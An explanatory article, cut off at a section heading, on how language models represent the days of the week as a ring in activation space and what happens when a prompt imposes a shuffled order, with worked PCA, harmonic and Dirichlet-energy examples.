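# When an order given in context contradicts a pretrained order in a language model's representations

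## Token representations, principal components and the question of conflicting orders

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. To do this, it turns each word into a long list of numbers. Treated as points in space, these lists often have a recognisable arrangement. The points for the days of the week, for example, lie on a ring in calendar order, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. The ring is a by-product of training on text that uses the days in their usual order.

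A prompt, the text that a user gives to the trained model, can contradict this arrangement. For example, a prompt might use the seven day names but treat Monday and Thursday as neighbours, then Thursday and Tuesday, and so on round a loop that ignores the calendar. The model has learned that Monday and Thursday are three days apart, but to predict this text well it has to treat them as adjacent. The order the model learned in training is the *pretrained order* (for the days, the calendar order). The order that exists only in the prompt is the *in-context order*, and the *shuffle* is the rearrangement that turns the pretrained order into the in-context order.

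The days could move into the new loop, so that the calendar ring disappears. The calendar ring could also stay exactly as it was, either because the model doesn't use the prompt's order or because it represents that order in a way that doesn't show in the positions of the days. Or both rings could be present at once, in different directions of the same space. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that found both rings. The calendar ring kept the directions along which the days differ most, and the new order appeared only in directions with less variation.

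David and Fomin ask whether a model stores the relations among a set of concepts and looks them up, or assembles them from the context when it needs them. The answer determines how far a researcher can rely on a map of those relations read from the model's internal representations. She can count on a calendar ring she has found once to appear in other prompts if the model stores the relations, but if the context can overwrite them, the ring holds only for prompts like the ones she measured.

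If the two orders coexist, the usual two-dimensional plot may miss one of them because it lies in other dimensions. *Representation biases* (2025) gives an example from a different setting, in which a network learned to output one easy and one hard feature of its input. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the network's second-to-last layer and the hard one for around 5%, although the network computed both. Someone who looked only at the directions of largest variation would have seen mostly the easy feature.

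*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. A clear ring in the in-context order could be inert in this sense, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from the ring alone that the model uses that order. Even a faint ring could affect the response.

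### From words to activation vectors

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "Monday" and the space before it often form a single token. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far.

The computation starts by replacing each token with a vector, its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

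*h*(layer ℓ) = *h*(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where *h* is the vector at one position. This running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The content of the residual stream at one position after one layer is an *activation vector*, or activation for short. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use "representation" and "activation" interchangeably, which is common in the field.

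The embedding of "Monday" is the same vector in every prompt, and only attention moves information between positions. So if the activation at "Monday" reflects an order that exists only in the prompt, attention heads must have brought that information there from earlier positions. Attention in these models can't draw on later positions, so the activation at the first "Monday" in a prompt contains no information about the text that follows it.

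The other consequence is that we might expect the old calendar ring to coexist with the new order by default. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the residual stream persists there unless a later layer actively deletes it, and that different layers can write to different sets of directions without interfering. For the new order to replace the old one, some layer has to cancel the calendar ring or add something so large that the ring becomes negligible by comparison. This expectation comes only from the architecture. A trained model may well contain such layers, and Elhage and colleagues report hints of components that delete what others have written.

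The model adopts the new order through *in-context learning*, which Lepori and colleagues define as a pretrained model temporarily adopting new behaviour based on examples or descriptions in the prompt, with no update to its parameters (the numbers fixed by training). Because the parameters don't change, any trace of the new order must be in the activations, and the order is lost when the prompt ends.

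A day name may occur many times in one prompt, and its activation varies with the text before it. To get one point per word, researchers take the activations of that word at a chosen layer and average them. The average is the word's *centroid*. The details vary between experiments:

- *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post that reproduces earlier experiments on Llama-3.1-8B (an open model from Meta), uses layer 26 of 32. It averages over the last 200 positions of a 1,400-token prompt, which gives about a dozen occurrences for each of its 16 words.
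- Lepori and colleagues average over a sliding window of 50 tokens, so that they can follow the centroids as the prompt gets longer.
- David and Fomin average over different prompts. They place each day in a range of questions, commands and short narratives, and take the activation at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model answers.

The *readout position* is the token at which researchers take the activation. Averaging activations across occurrences keeps what they have in common and cancels much of the rest, so a plot of these averages, or centroids, can look much tidier than a plot of the individual activations.

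### Principal component analysis on seven centroids

Points with thousands of dimensions can't be plotted directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the points differ most, which can then serve as the axes of a flat plot. Barez and colleagues mention an early use on neural networks by Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to a small recurrent network to follow its internal state through a sentence word by word.

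An invented example, with three coordinates in place of thousands, is enough to show the steps.

| Day | Centroid | Centroid minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (26, 10, 50) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Tuesday | (24, 15, 50) | (4, 5, 0) |
| Wednesday | (18, 16, 51) | (−2, 6, 1) |
| Thursday | (15, 13, 48) | (−5, 3, −2) |
| Friday | (15, 7, 52) | (−5, −3, 2) |
| Saturday | (18, 4, 49) | (−2, −6, −1) |
| Sunday | (24, 5, 50) | (4, −5, 0) |

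The first step is to subtract the mean of the seven points, which here is (20, 10, 50). The third coordinate is large for every day, so its size has nothing to do with how the days differ. Real activations also have a large part in common, and David and Fomin call this subtraction essential for exposing the order.

The next step is to find the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component. The variance of the points along a vector *a* of length one is *a*ᵀ*Sa*, where *S* is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* that the direction of greatest variance satisfies *Sa* = λ*a*, which makes it an eigenvector of *S*, and that λ is the variance along it. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier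 ones.

The three coordinates in the table are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the coordinate axes. In a real model, each component combines thousands of coordinates. The squared values in the three centred columns add up to 126, 140 and 10. Dividing these sums by six, one less than the number of points, gives variances of 21, 23.3 and 1.7.

The last step is to rank the coordinates by variance. The second coordinate has 50.7% of the total variance, so it becomes the first principal component. The first coordinate becomes the second component, with 45.7%, and the third stays third, with 3.6%. Components that carry more variance are called *leading*, and those that carry less are called *lower*.

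On a plot of the first two components, the days form a ring in calendar order. Monday lies 5.4 units from Tuesday and 11.6 from Thursday, measured in all three coordinates. The ring needs two components because along the first alone it collapses onto a line, where Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, as do Wednesday and Saturday.

Such a plot can show which days are next to each other, but some other features are meaningless. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the sign of each component is arbitrary, so the ring may appear mirrored. If the ring were perfectly round, the two components would have equal variance, and the axes could point anywhere in its plane.

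The number of points also limits how many dimensions they can span. After the subtraction, the seven vectors add up to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the other six, and together they span at most six dimensions, however many coordinates the model has. David and Fomin give the general rule that *N* centroids span at most *N*−1 dimensions. One ring takes up two of the six dimensions, and the remaining four are enough for a second ring in another order, though a plot of the two leading components would not show it.

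### Showing an order and stating an order

One of the two ways to put a new order into a prompt is to show it through examples, usually with a task called *graph tracing*. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. The experimenter assigns a word to each point, starts somewhere, and keeps moving to a randomly chosen neighbour, writing down each word on the way. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* uses a 4×4 grid, where one walk begins "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the word before it. The model receives only the words, with no hint that there is a grid.

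*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the task on 3×3 and 4×4 grids, keeps only nouns that form a single token when preceded by a space. With one token per word, each occurrence has one activation and each possible next word has one probability.

The graph can be a ring of the days of the week in a shuffled order, for instance Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Friday and back to Monday. A walk on it might run "Monday Thursday Tuesday Thursday Monday Friday Sunday". The valid continuations are Sunday's neighbours on the ring, Wednesday and Friday, whereas Monday follows Sunday in the calendar. The standard score is the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours. A model that gave Wednesday 0.35, Friday 0.25 and Monday 0.30 would score 0.60.

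For graphs that form a line, Lepori and colleagues replace the walk with randomly selected pairs of words that are adjacent on the line. The last word of one pair and the first word of the next may not be adjacent on the line, so only the step within each pair is evidence of the order.

A model can score well without representing the graph as a whole. Every step in a walk joins two neighbours, so a model that repeats whatever came after "Monday" last time will always predict a valid neighbour. This is one reason researchers examine the centroids as well as the predictions.

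The other way is to state the order as a rule. David and Fomin write prompts of the form "the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday, ...", with no examples, and add that the normal meaning of the words no longer applies. A *stated order* is an in-context order that the prompt declares in this way. The prompt can give it as a numbered list or as a set of statements about which items are adjacent. A list of seven days has two ends, so to make it a ring the prompt has to add that the last day leads back to the first. A walk on a ring doesn't need this addition because it crosses that link as often as any other.

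A walk repeats each adjacency many times but contains no statement of an order and no instruction to set the calendar aside. The model can only infer this from which words repeatedly appear together. A rule may give each adjacency just once, but it makes the conflict explicit. Lepori and colleagues use both kinds of prompt for grids. In one condition the model has to infer the layout from a walk, and in another the prompt lists the coordinates of every word.

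Studies that use different prompts also tend to measure activations at different positions. In graph tracing, researchers usually average the activations at the words of the walk. David and Fomin measure at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the rule and a question or remark about one of the days. If an experiment with examples and an experiment with a rule disagree about which order dominates, the cause may be the form of the prompt, the position where activations were measured, or both.

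## How pretraining places the days of the week on a ring

Whether a prompt shows a new order or states it, the model starts from the same calendar ring. How hard that ring is to displace depends partly on how much of the variation among the days it accounts for, which depends on how people use the names of the days in text.

### Finding the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that a language model represents in more than one dimension, at a time when many researchers assumed that each concept was a single direction in activation space. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A concept that fills a plane should use many dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. They therefore grouped similar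 dictionary vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the result. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, one showed the seven days on a circle in calendar order. Others showed the months and the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

Two unrelated one-dimensional features can look like a single two-dimensional one on a plot. Engels and colleagues therefore measured how well each group could be split, either into two statistically independent features or into features that are never active together. The weekday group was the ninth hardest to split of the 1,000, on a score combining both measures.

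The circle's rank among the principal components depends on which activations are analyzed, even when no prompt contains a competing order. In the reconstructions from the dictionary, the circle usually lay in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the group was active. When Engels and colleagues ran PCA on activations at the day's own token in a set of arithmetic prompts, the circle lay in the first two components at many layers.

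The arithmetic prompts had the form "Two days from Monday is", with seven starting days and seven durations, for 49 questions in total. Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, although it also has the circle. Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle through *activation patching*, which means replacing an activation during a run and checking whether the answer changes. They located the circle within the top five components at the day's token, moved the activation to another day's point on it, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the model towards the other day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation.

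The circle therefore gives later layers the day the question is about. But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the answer by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. The weekday circle is present at the day's token, but the model combines the day and the duration at the last token of the prompt, around layer 18, and no reliable circle appears there until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers patched the part of the activation that holds the result of "6+8=" into questions about months, the model often answered February, the month that 14 corresponds to after subtracting 12. Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made the model output 14. The same held for weekdays.

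### From word counts to sines and cosines

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ring to how often words occur near each other. Its theory is about word-embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models and learn one fixed vector per word from these counts alone.

Let *P*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together within a short window of text, and let *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) be their separate probabilities. Karkada and colleagues combine them into

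*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)].

This is positive when two words occur together more often than chance and negative when they occur together less often. Training gives the words vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce *M*. The eigenvectors of *M* therefore determine the principal components of the word vectors, and the corresponding eigenvalues determine the variance along each component.

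The central assumption is that, for words like the days, *M* depends only on how far apart the two words are in the calendar. Monday and Tuesday then have the same value as Saturday and Sunday. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because moving every day forward by the same amount changes nothing. For the seven days, *M* has only four possible values: *c*₀ for a day with itself, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ for days one, two and three apart. The row for Monday is *c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₃, *c*₂, *c*₁. Each later row, from Tuesday to Sunday, is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front, so the matrix for the days is *circulant*.

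The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are sines and cosines. To see this for the days, number them *j* = 0 to 6 and give day *j* the value cos(θ*j*), where θ is a whole multiple *n* of 360°/7, so that the wave closes up after a week. Multiplying by *M* replaces the value at day *j* with a weighted sum over all seven days. The two days at distance *d* contribute

*c*_d [cos(θ(*j* + *d*)) + cos(θ(*j* − *d*))] = 2*c*_d cos(θ*d*) cos(θ*j*).

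Each contribution is a multiple of the original value cos(θ*j*), so the whole sum is too, and the multiple is the eigenvalue

λₙ = *c*₀ + 2*c*₁ cos θ + 2*c*₂ cos 2θ + 2*c*₃ cos 3θ.

The same calculation with sines gives the same eigenvalue. Each wave therefore has two components with equal variance, a cosine and a sine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. PCA removes the case *n* = 0, in which every day has the same value, when it subtracts the mean.

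Proposition 1 of Karkada and colleagues states this for any evenly spaced set of *L* words on a closed loop, provided that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce *M* in full. The principal-component coordinates of word *i* are

√(2/*L*) · [√λ₁ cos(*k*₁*x*ᵢ), √λ₁ sin(*k*₁*x*ᵢ), √λ₂ cos(*k*₂*x*ᵢ), √λ₂ sin(*k*₂*x*ᵢ), …].

Here *x*ᵢ is the word's position on a loop of length 2. Setting *k*ₙ = π*n* makes wave *n* complete *n* cycles per loop, and λₙ is its eigenvalue. Every wave has a partner when there are seven words, but with an even number of words, such as the twelve months, the last wave has none.

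The proposition doesn't determine which wave has the largest variance, because that depends on how *M* changes with distance. Corollary 2 assumes an exponential decline,

*C*(Δ*x*) = Σₘ exp(−|Δ*x* + 2*m*|/σ),

where Δ*x* is the distance between two words and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The sum runs over all whole numbers *m*, because a mention of Monday near a Thursday may refer to the Monday of that week, the week after or any other. The amplitude *a*ₙ, which takes the place of √λₙ in the coordinates, then satisfies

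*a*ₙ² = (2/*L*) · (1 − *q*²) / (1 − 2*q* cos(2π*n*/*L*) + *q*²), with *q* = exp(−2/(σ*L*)).

*q* is the factor by which each exponential shrinks per step along the loop. When *L* is very large, the amplitude approaches *a*ₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²*k*ₙ²)). In both versions the amplitude falls as *n* rises. The slowest wave therefore has the most variance, so a plot of the two leading components shows a ring in calendar order.

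### How well the explanation holds up

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, using counts from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The values of *M* for pairs of months depended mostly on the interval between them, and the exponential curve fitted well except where a month was paired with itself. Embeddings computed from the counts had the predicted shape, and so did the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory predicted the absolute size of the components less accurately. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the simplifying assumption that *M* has no negative eigenvalues, which does not hold for real text.

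They also tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the matrix. They set *P*(*i*, *j*) equal to *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) for every pair of months, which makes *M* zero for those pairs. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the full vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order.

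Information about the order of the months remained in how often they occur near other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Much of the vocabulary varies with the seasons in this way, so zeroing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects the pattern. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this by computing embeddings for the twelve months and just ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero. The circle reappeared, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not restore it. Nobody ran the equivalent test on weekdays, whose order would have to survive through words tied to particular days.

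This robustness applies to changes in the training text, but even a short context within a prompt can alter the geometry of the activations. "May" is also a verb, and when Karkada and colleagues gave the model the word alone, its activation lay off the circle of months at every layer. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", the context moved the activation towards its calendar position as it passed through the layers.

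Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which words occur in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus. PCA on only the twelve month columns of these records gave a circle without a neural network, and a small network trained to compress and reconstruct the records also learned the circle. But in a simplified version with twelve artificial features, the circle disappeared once the network had enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction. Cyclic statistics in the text may therefore not be enough to produce a circle, and the network may also need some pressure to compress, such as limited width or a penalty on large weights.

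In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory beyond loops in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. A *group* is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as shifting every month by the same number of places. Storan and colleagues proved that if a group acting on a set of words leaves *M* unchanged, the group determines which patterns can appear in the embeddings, and the text determines only how large each pattern is. For shifts round a loop, the patterns are the sines and cosines of Proposition 1. For the major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, where the operations are transposition and inversion, the theory gives the circle of fifths, and its predictions matched the measured chord embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and constellations, the patterns are waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues acknowledge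 that the theorems cover trained word embeddings, and that whether they apply to a language model's activations is an empirical question.

### Two more orders inside the calendar ring

The calendar ring seen on a plot is only the first of the waves in Proposition 1. Seven centroids can span six dimensions, which form three pairs of components. Each pair is a *harmonic*, in which the days go round a circle once, twice or three times per week.

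In the first harmonic, each day is 360/7 ≈ 51.4° further around the circle than the day before. The step is 102.9° in the second harmonic and 154.3° in the third, so different days end up next to each other. For example, Thursday is three days after Monday, which puts it 3 × 102.9° ≈ 308.6° further around in the second harmonic, or 51.4° away in the other direction. That is the smallest angle between any two days in any of the three circles, so Monday and Thursday are neighbours in the second harmonic. The table gives the angle between two days, measured the short way round, and the order in which the days appear.

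| Harmonic | One day apart | Two days apart | Three days apart | Order round the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.4° | 102.9° | 154.3° | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday |
| Second | 102.9° | 154.3° | 51.4° | Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday |
| Third | 154.3° | 51.4° | 102.9° | Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday |

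Days three apart are adjacent in the second harmonic, and days two apart are adjacent in the third. Connecting the days in calendar order produces a heptagon in the first harmonic and a seven-pointed star in both the second and third.

The formula in Corollary 2 gives a rough idea of how much of the variance the two stars (the second and third harmonics) have. If *q* is ½, each exponential halves with every day of separation, and the first harmonic has 58% of the variance among the seven days, the second 25% and the third 17%. A slower decline increases the first harmonic's share, but as *q* approaches 1 the shares approach 66%, 20% and 13%. Under an exponential decline, the two stars together therefore always have about a third of the variance or more. Real percentages may well differ. The mismatch that Karkada and colleagues found in each month's value with itself adds the same amount to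 every eigenvalue, which keeps the harmonics in order but changes their shares.

Storan and colleagues measured the second harmonic directly in embeddings of the months, using a Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words. The first two components formed the once-a-year circle, with a median step of 31° per month (30° in theory). The third and fourth formed the twice-a-year circle, with a median step of 66° (60° in theory). If the days behave in the same way, the third and fourth components of an ordinary calendar ring already place Monday next to Thursday and Friday, so an apparent new order in those components could come from the harmonics rather than from the context.

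The days may not follow the pattern exactly, because the symmetry treats all seven days as interchangeable, and weekdays differ from weekends. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports angles between adjacent days in Llama-3.1-8B ranging from about 44° to 60°, whereas perfect symmetry would make each angle 51.4°. The less symmetric the days are, the more the principal components will mix the harmonics and the less regular the stars will be.

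### Seven points without a line between them

Drawing the ring as a closed curve suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday. *Spokes, Not a Ring*, released in October 2026, tests the idea more thoroughly and reports evidence against it.

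Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids at layer 2. They then moved the activation of the day's token along the curve in equal steps and measured how much a later activation at the end of the sentence changed. A step near a day changed it very little, whereas the same step between two days changed it a lot. On average, the later activation was 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the curve between the days as at the days themselves in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. In Llama and Mistral, the regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

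*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which moving activations along a similar curve changed the model's output smoothly. That intervention was at layer 28, close to the output, so few later layers could amplify or suppress a difference. Gupta and colleagues used the same arithmetic prompts but intervened at the day's token in layer 2, and the output changed in jumps.

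They also looked for anything that might occupy the space between the days:

- Explicit clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° round the ring, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A push of equal size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.
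- Prompts that hesitate between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activation towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke. It didn't settle between the two days.

Low sensitivity is indirect evidence of where a model's activations normally lie, and Gupta and colleagues say that further work is needed to establish whether it is reliable. Part of the effect comes from the output scores for the day names, although the sevenfold pattern remained when they excluded those scores. There are only seven days, so separate points are less surprising than they would be for colours or temperatures. However, only the arrangement of the seven points matters for the conflict between two orders.

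Ordinary text appears to change that arrangement very little. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day, and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while adjacent days are 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the mean of the seven versions from each version. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together and so left their arrangement intact. At tokens after the day name, the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size, so an experiment that uses activations from later in a prompt may start from a much weaker ring.

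## The shuffled-weekday experiment

Most text shifts the activations of all seven days together, which leaves the calendar ring intact. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that affects each day differently. The prompt was filled with pairs of neighbouring days from a ring in shuffled order. The calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components of the days' activations, and a ring in the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

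More broadly, they asked whether a model changes how it represents a familiar word when the prompt gives that word a new role. If a prompt introduces a product called "strawberry", for example, the model should ideally stop treating the word as the name of a fruit. Most of their experiments used words with no familiar order, but the days were the hard case because the model had already learned a strong order for them.

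### The prompt and the measurement

Park and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B. For rings, they replaced the usual random walk with random pairs of words that were neighbours on the ring. A weekday prompt might contain "Monday Thursday", then "Saturday Tuesday", then "Sunday Thursday".

A ring avoids a problem that Park and colleagues found with their 4×4 grid. A random walk on a grid visits the four central words more often than the words at the edge. As a result, the plotted grid had wider spacing in the middle than at the edge. On a ring, every word has two neighbours and occurs equally often, so differences in frequency can't distort the plot.

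They computed the centroids over the last 50 tokens of the prompt, or over the whole prompt if it was shorter. In longer prompts, this window excludes the earliest occurrences, when the model had seen little of the new order. A short prompt might not contain every day, so they ran seven prompts, each starting from a different day. They then ran PCA on the seven centroids at layer 21.

### Which shuffle?

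Park and colleagues write that they shuffled the days randomly, and that the links in the displayed example join days that aren't neighbours in the calendar. They don't list the exact order, and there appears to be no public code that would show it.

The best clue to the new order is a Bluesky thread in which the paper's first author, Core Francisco Park (Parkg, 2025), describes the task as navigating the days in an unusual way: "Mon -> Thu -> Sun, etc." Both steps go forward three days, and continuing the pattern gives Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday and back to Monday. This fits the published plot, in which the new links form a star when drawn across the calendar ring.

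Other orders fit too. Seven days can form 360 rings if direction and starting point don't matter. Only 23 of these place no calendar neighbours side by side, and five of those 23 include Monday, Thursday and Sunday in a row. One of the five is Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday, Friday, Wednesday, Saturday, which mixes steps of two and three days. A random shuffle would separate all calendar neighbours only about 6% of the time, so Park and colleagues may well have chosen the displayed order deliberately.

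The choice of shuffle matters because steps of three days also produce the second harmonic of the calendar ring, which may already occupy the third and fourth components before the model reads a new order. With one of the four irregular orders, harmonics would be a less likely explanation for the ring in those components.

### Words without a familiar order

When the words had no strong pretrained order, the structure given in context appeared in the leading principal components. With 16 words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" arranged on a grid, the first two components at layer 26 came to resemble the grid as the prompt grew from 200 to 1,400 tokens.

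Park and colleagues also put ten fruits and vegetables on a ring. These words are somewhat related in meaning, and the model's earlier layers reflected this. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were fairly close together. By layer 26, they were on nearly opposite sides of the plot, matching their positions on the ring in the prompt. The separation was clearer with 400 tokens of context than with 100.

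The food words therefore show a mild version of the weekday conflict, and their representations follow the in-context order in the deeper layers. The outcomes may differ because the calendar accounts for much more of the variation among the days than the similarity of two fruits does among foods. However, Park and colleagues didn't vary only the strength of the pretrained structure. The two rings also differ in size, and the weekday plot comes from layer 21 while the clearest food plot comes from layer 26.

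The new structure doesn't always appear in the first component, even when there is no pretrained weekday order to contradict it. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from the same family, the ring appeared in the second and third components. Park and colleagues plotted the rings for the four additional models at layers 10 to 20, but used the last layer for the grids. The choice of layer and components can therefore affect whether a ring is visible.

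### Two rings in four components

In the weekday experiment, the first two components at layer 21 showed the days in a ring in their usual order. Lines joining neighbours in the shuffled order crossed the middle of this ring and formed a star. In the third and fourth components, the days formed a ring in the shuffled order, so the same lines traced its outline.

Both plots show the same seven centroids. Each day has one position in the calendar plane and another in the plane of the new ring, and its distance from any other day depends on both. Suppose the shuffle used steps of three days and both rings are perfect circles, with a radius of 2 for the calendar ring and 1 for the new ring. The squared distances in the two planes then add up as follows.

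| Pair | In the calendar plane | In the new plane | Sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Monday and Thursday | 15.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

Monday is still much closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, even though the representations also contain a complete ring in the new order. A researcher who compared only total distances would conclude that the days were in calendar order.

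The radii in this example are invented, because Park and colleagues don't report how much variance each component has. Their statement that the new structure does not dominate is based on the ranking of the components, which would be the same whether the calendar plane had slightly more variance than the new plane or twenty times as much.

They also show the weekday plots only for layer 21 of 32. Gupta and colleagues expect early and middle layers to represent the day itself and late layers to represent the model's prediction of the next token. Layer 21 could contain some of each, in which case part of the new ring may reflect which days the model predicts next. Plots from the first layer to the last would show where the new ring first appears and whether it ever overtakes the calendar ring, as the new positions of "apple" and "orange" overtook their old ones.

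### Measuring the fit with Dirichlet energy

Plots show whether a ring is recognisable, but following its growth requires a number. Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*, which is low when words that are neighbours in a graph have similar representations:

*E* = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖².

Here *h*ᵢ is the centroid of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the squared distances between the centroids of neighbouring words. It includes each pair of neighbours twice, once in each direction. The example below counts each pair once, which halves every value and leaves comparisons unchanged.

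In a hypothetical example with three words, Monday links to Thursday and Thursday links to Sunday, and their two-dimensional centroids are Monday (0, 0), Thursday (4, 1) and Sunday (1, 2).

| Link | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Thursday to Sunday | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Energy | 25 | 2 | 27 |

The first coordinate resembles the calendar, with Monday and Sunday close together and Thursday far from both. The second puts Thursday halfway between the other two, consistent with the links. Almost all the energy comes from the first coordinate, so the total of 27 barely reflects how well the second fits the graph. It therefore makes sense to compute the energy separately for different principal components when two orders may be present.

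For words without a familiar order, the energy fell as the prompt got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. A low value can be misleading, though, because the energy would also be zero if all the words had the same representation, which would no longer reflect the graph. Moving every word closer to the centre also reduces the energy without changing the arrangement. Park and colleagues checked for this by rescaling the representations to a fixed variance. The curves kept their general shape but became noisier, especially for rings.

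### Where the energy falls for the days

For the days of the week, Park and colleagues computed the energy on all components, on the first and second, and on the third and fourth. They report that the energy is minimised in the third and fourth, where the new ring appears. They give no numbers in the text for how far it falls.

Geometry helps explain why the energy in the first two components can't fall much while the calendar ring remains there. On a circle of radius *r*, two points separated by an angle θ are 2*r* sin(θ/2) apart. If the shuffle used steps of three days, neighbours in the new order are 154.3° apart on the calendar ring, with a squared distance of 3.80*r*². On a ring in the new order, they are 51.4° apart, with a squared distance of 0.75*r*². For rings of equal size, the calendar ring therefore has about five times the energy.

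No other arrangement of the days with the same variance has a higher energy on this graph. The weekday result therefore fits poorly with Park and colleagues' hypothesis that the model arranges words to minimise the energy. The minimisation is at most partial, because the components with the most variance hold this highest-energy arrangement.

The energy curve is in one respect better evidence than the plots, because it shows the fit improving as the model reads more examples. Harmonics of the calendar ring would be present from the start of the prompt, so they wouldn't by themselves explain that improvement. But Park and colleagues plot these energies only for very short contexts, from roughly 6 to 30 tokens, and 30 tokens hold about fifteen pairs, or two examples of each link.

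Averaging could produce some of the fall in energy in this range. A centroid based on a few occurrences varies a lot with the surrounding text. This random variation raises the energy by moving linked words apart, and it shrinks as each average includes more occurrences. Thirty tokens contain five times as many occurrences as six, so the random part of the squared distances would be about a fifth as large, even if the model had learned nothing about the new order. Park and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the weekday energies to a fixed variance, or whether they recomputed the principal components at each length. A comparison with equally long prompts of randomly paired days would separate the effect of averaging from that of the new order.

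### The predictions change sides

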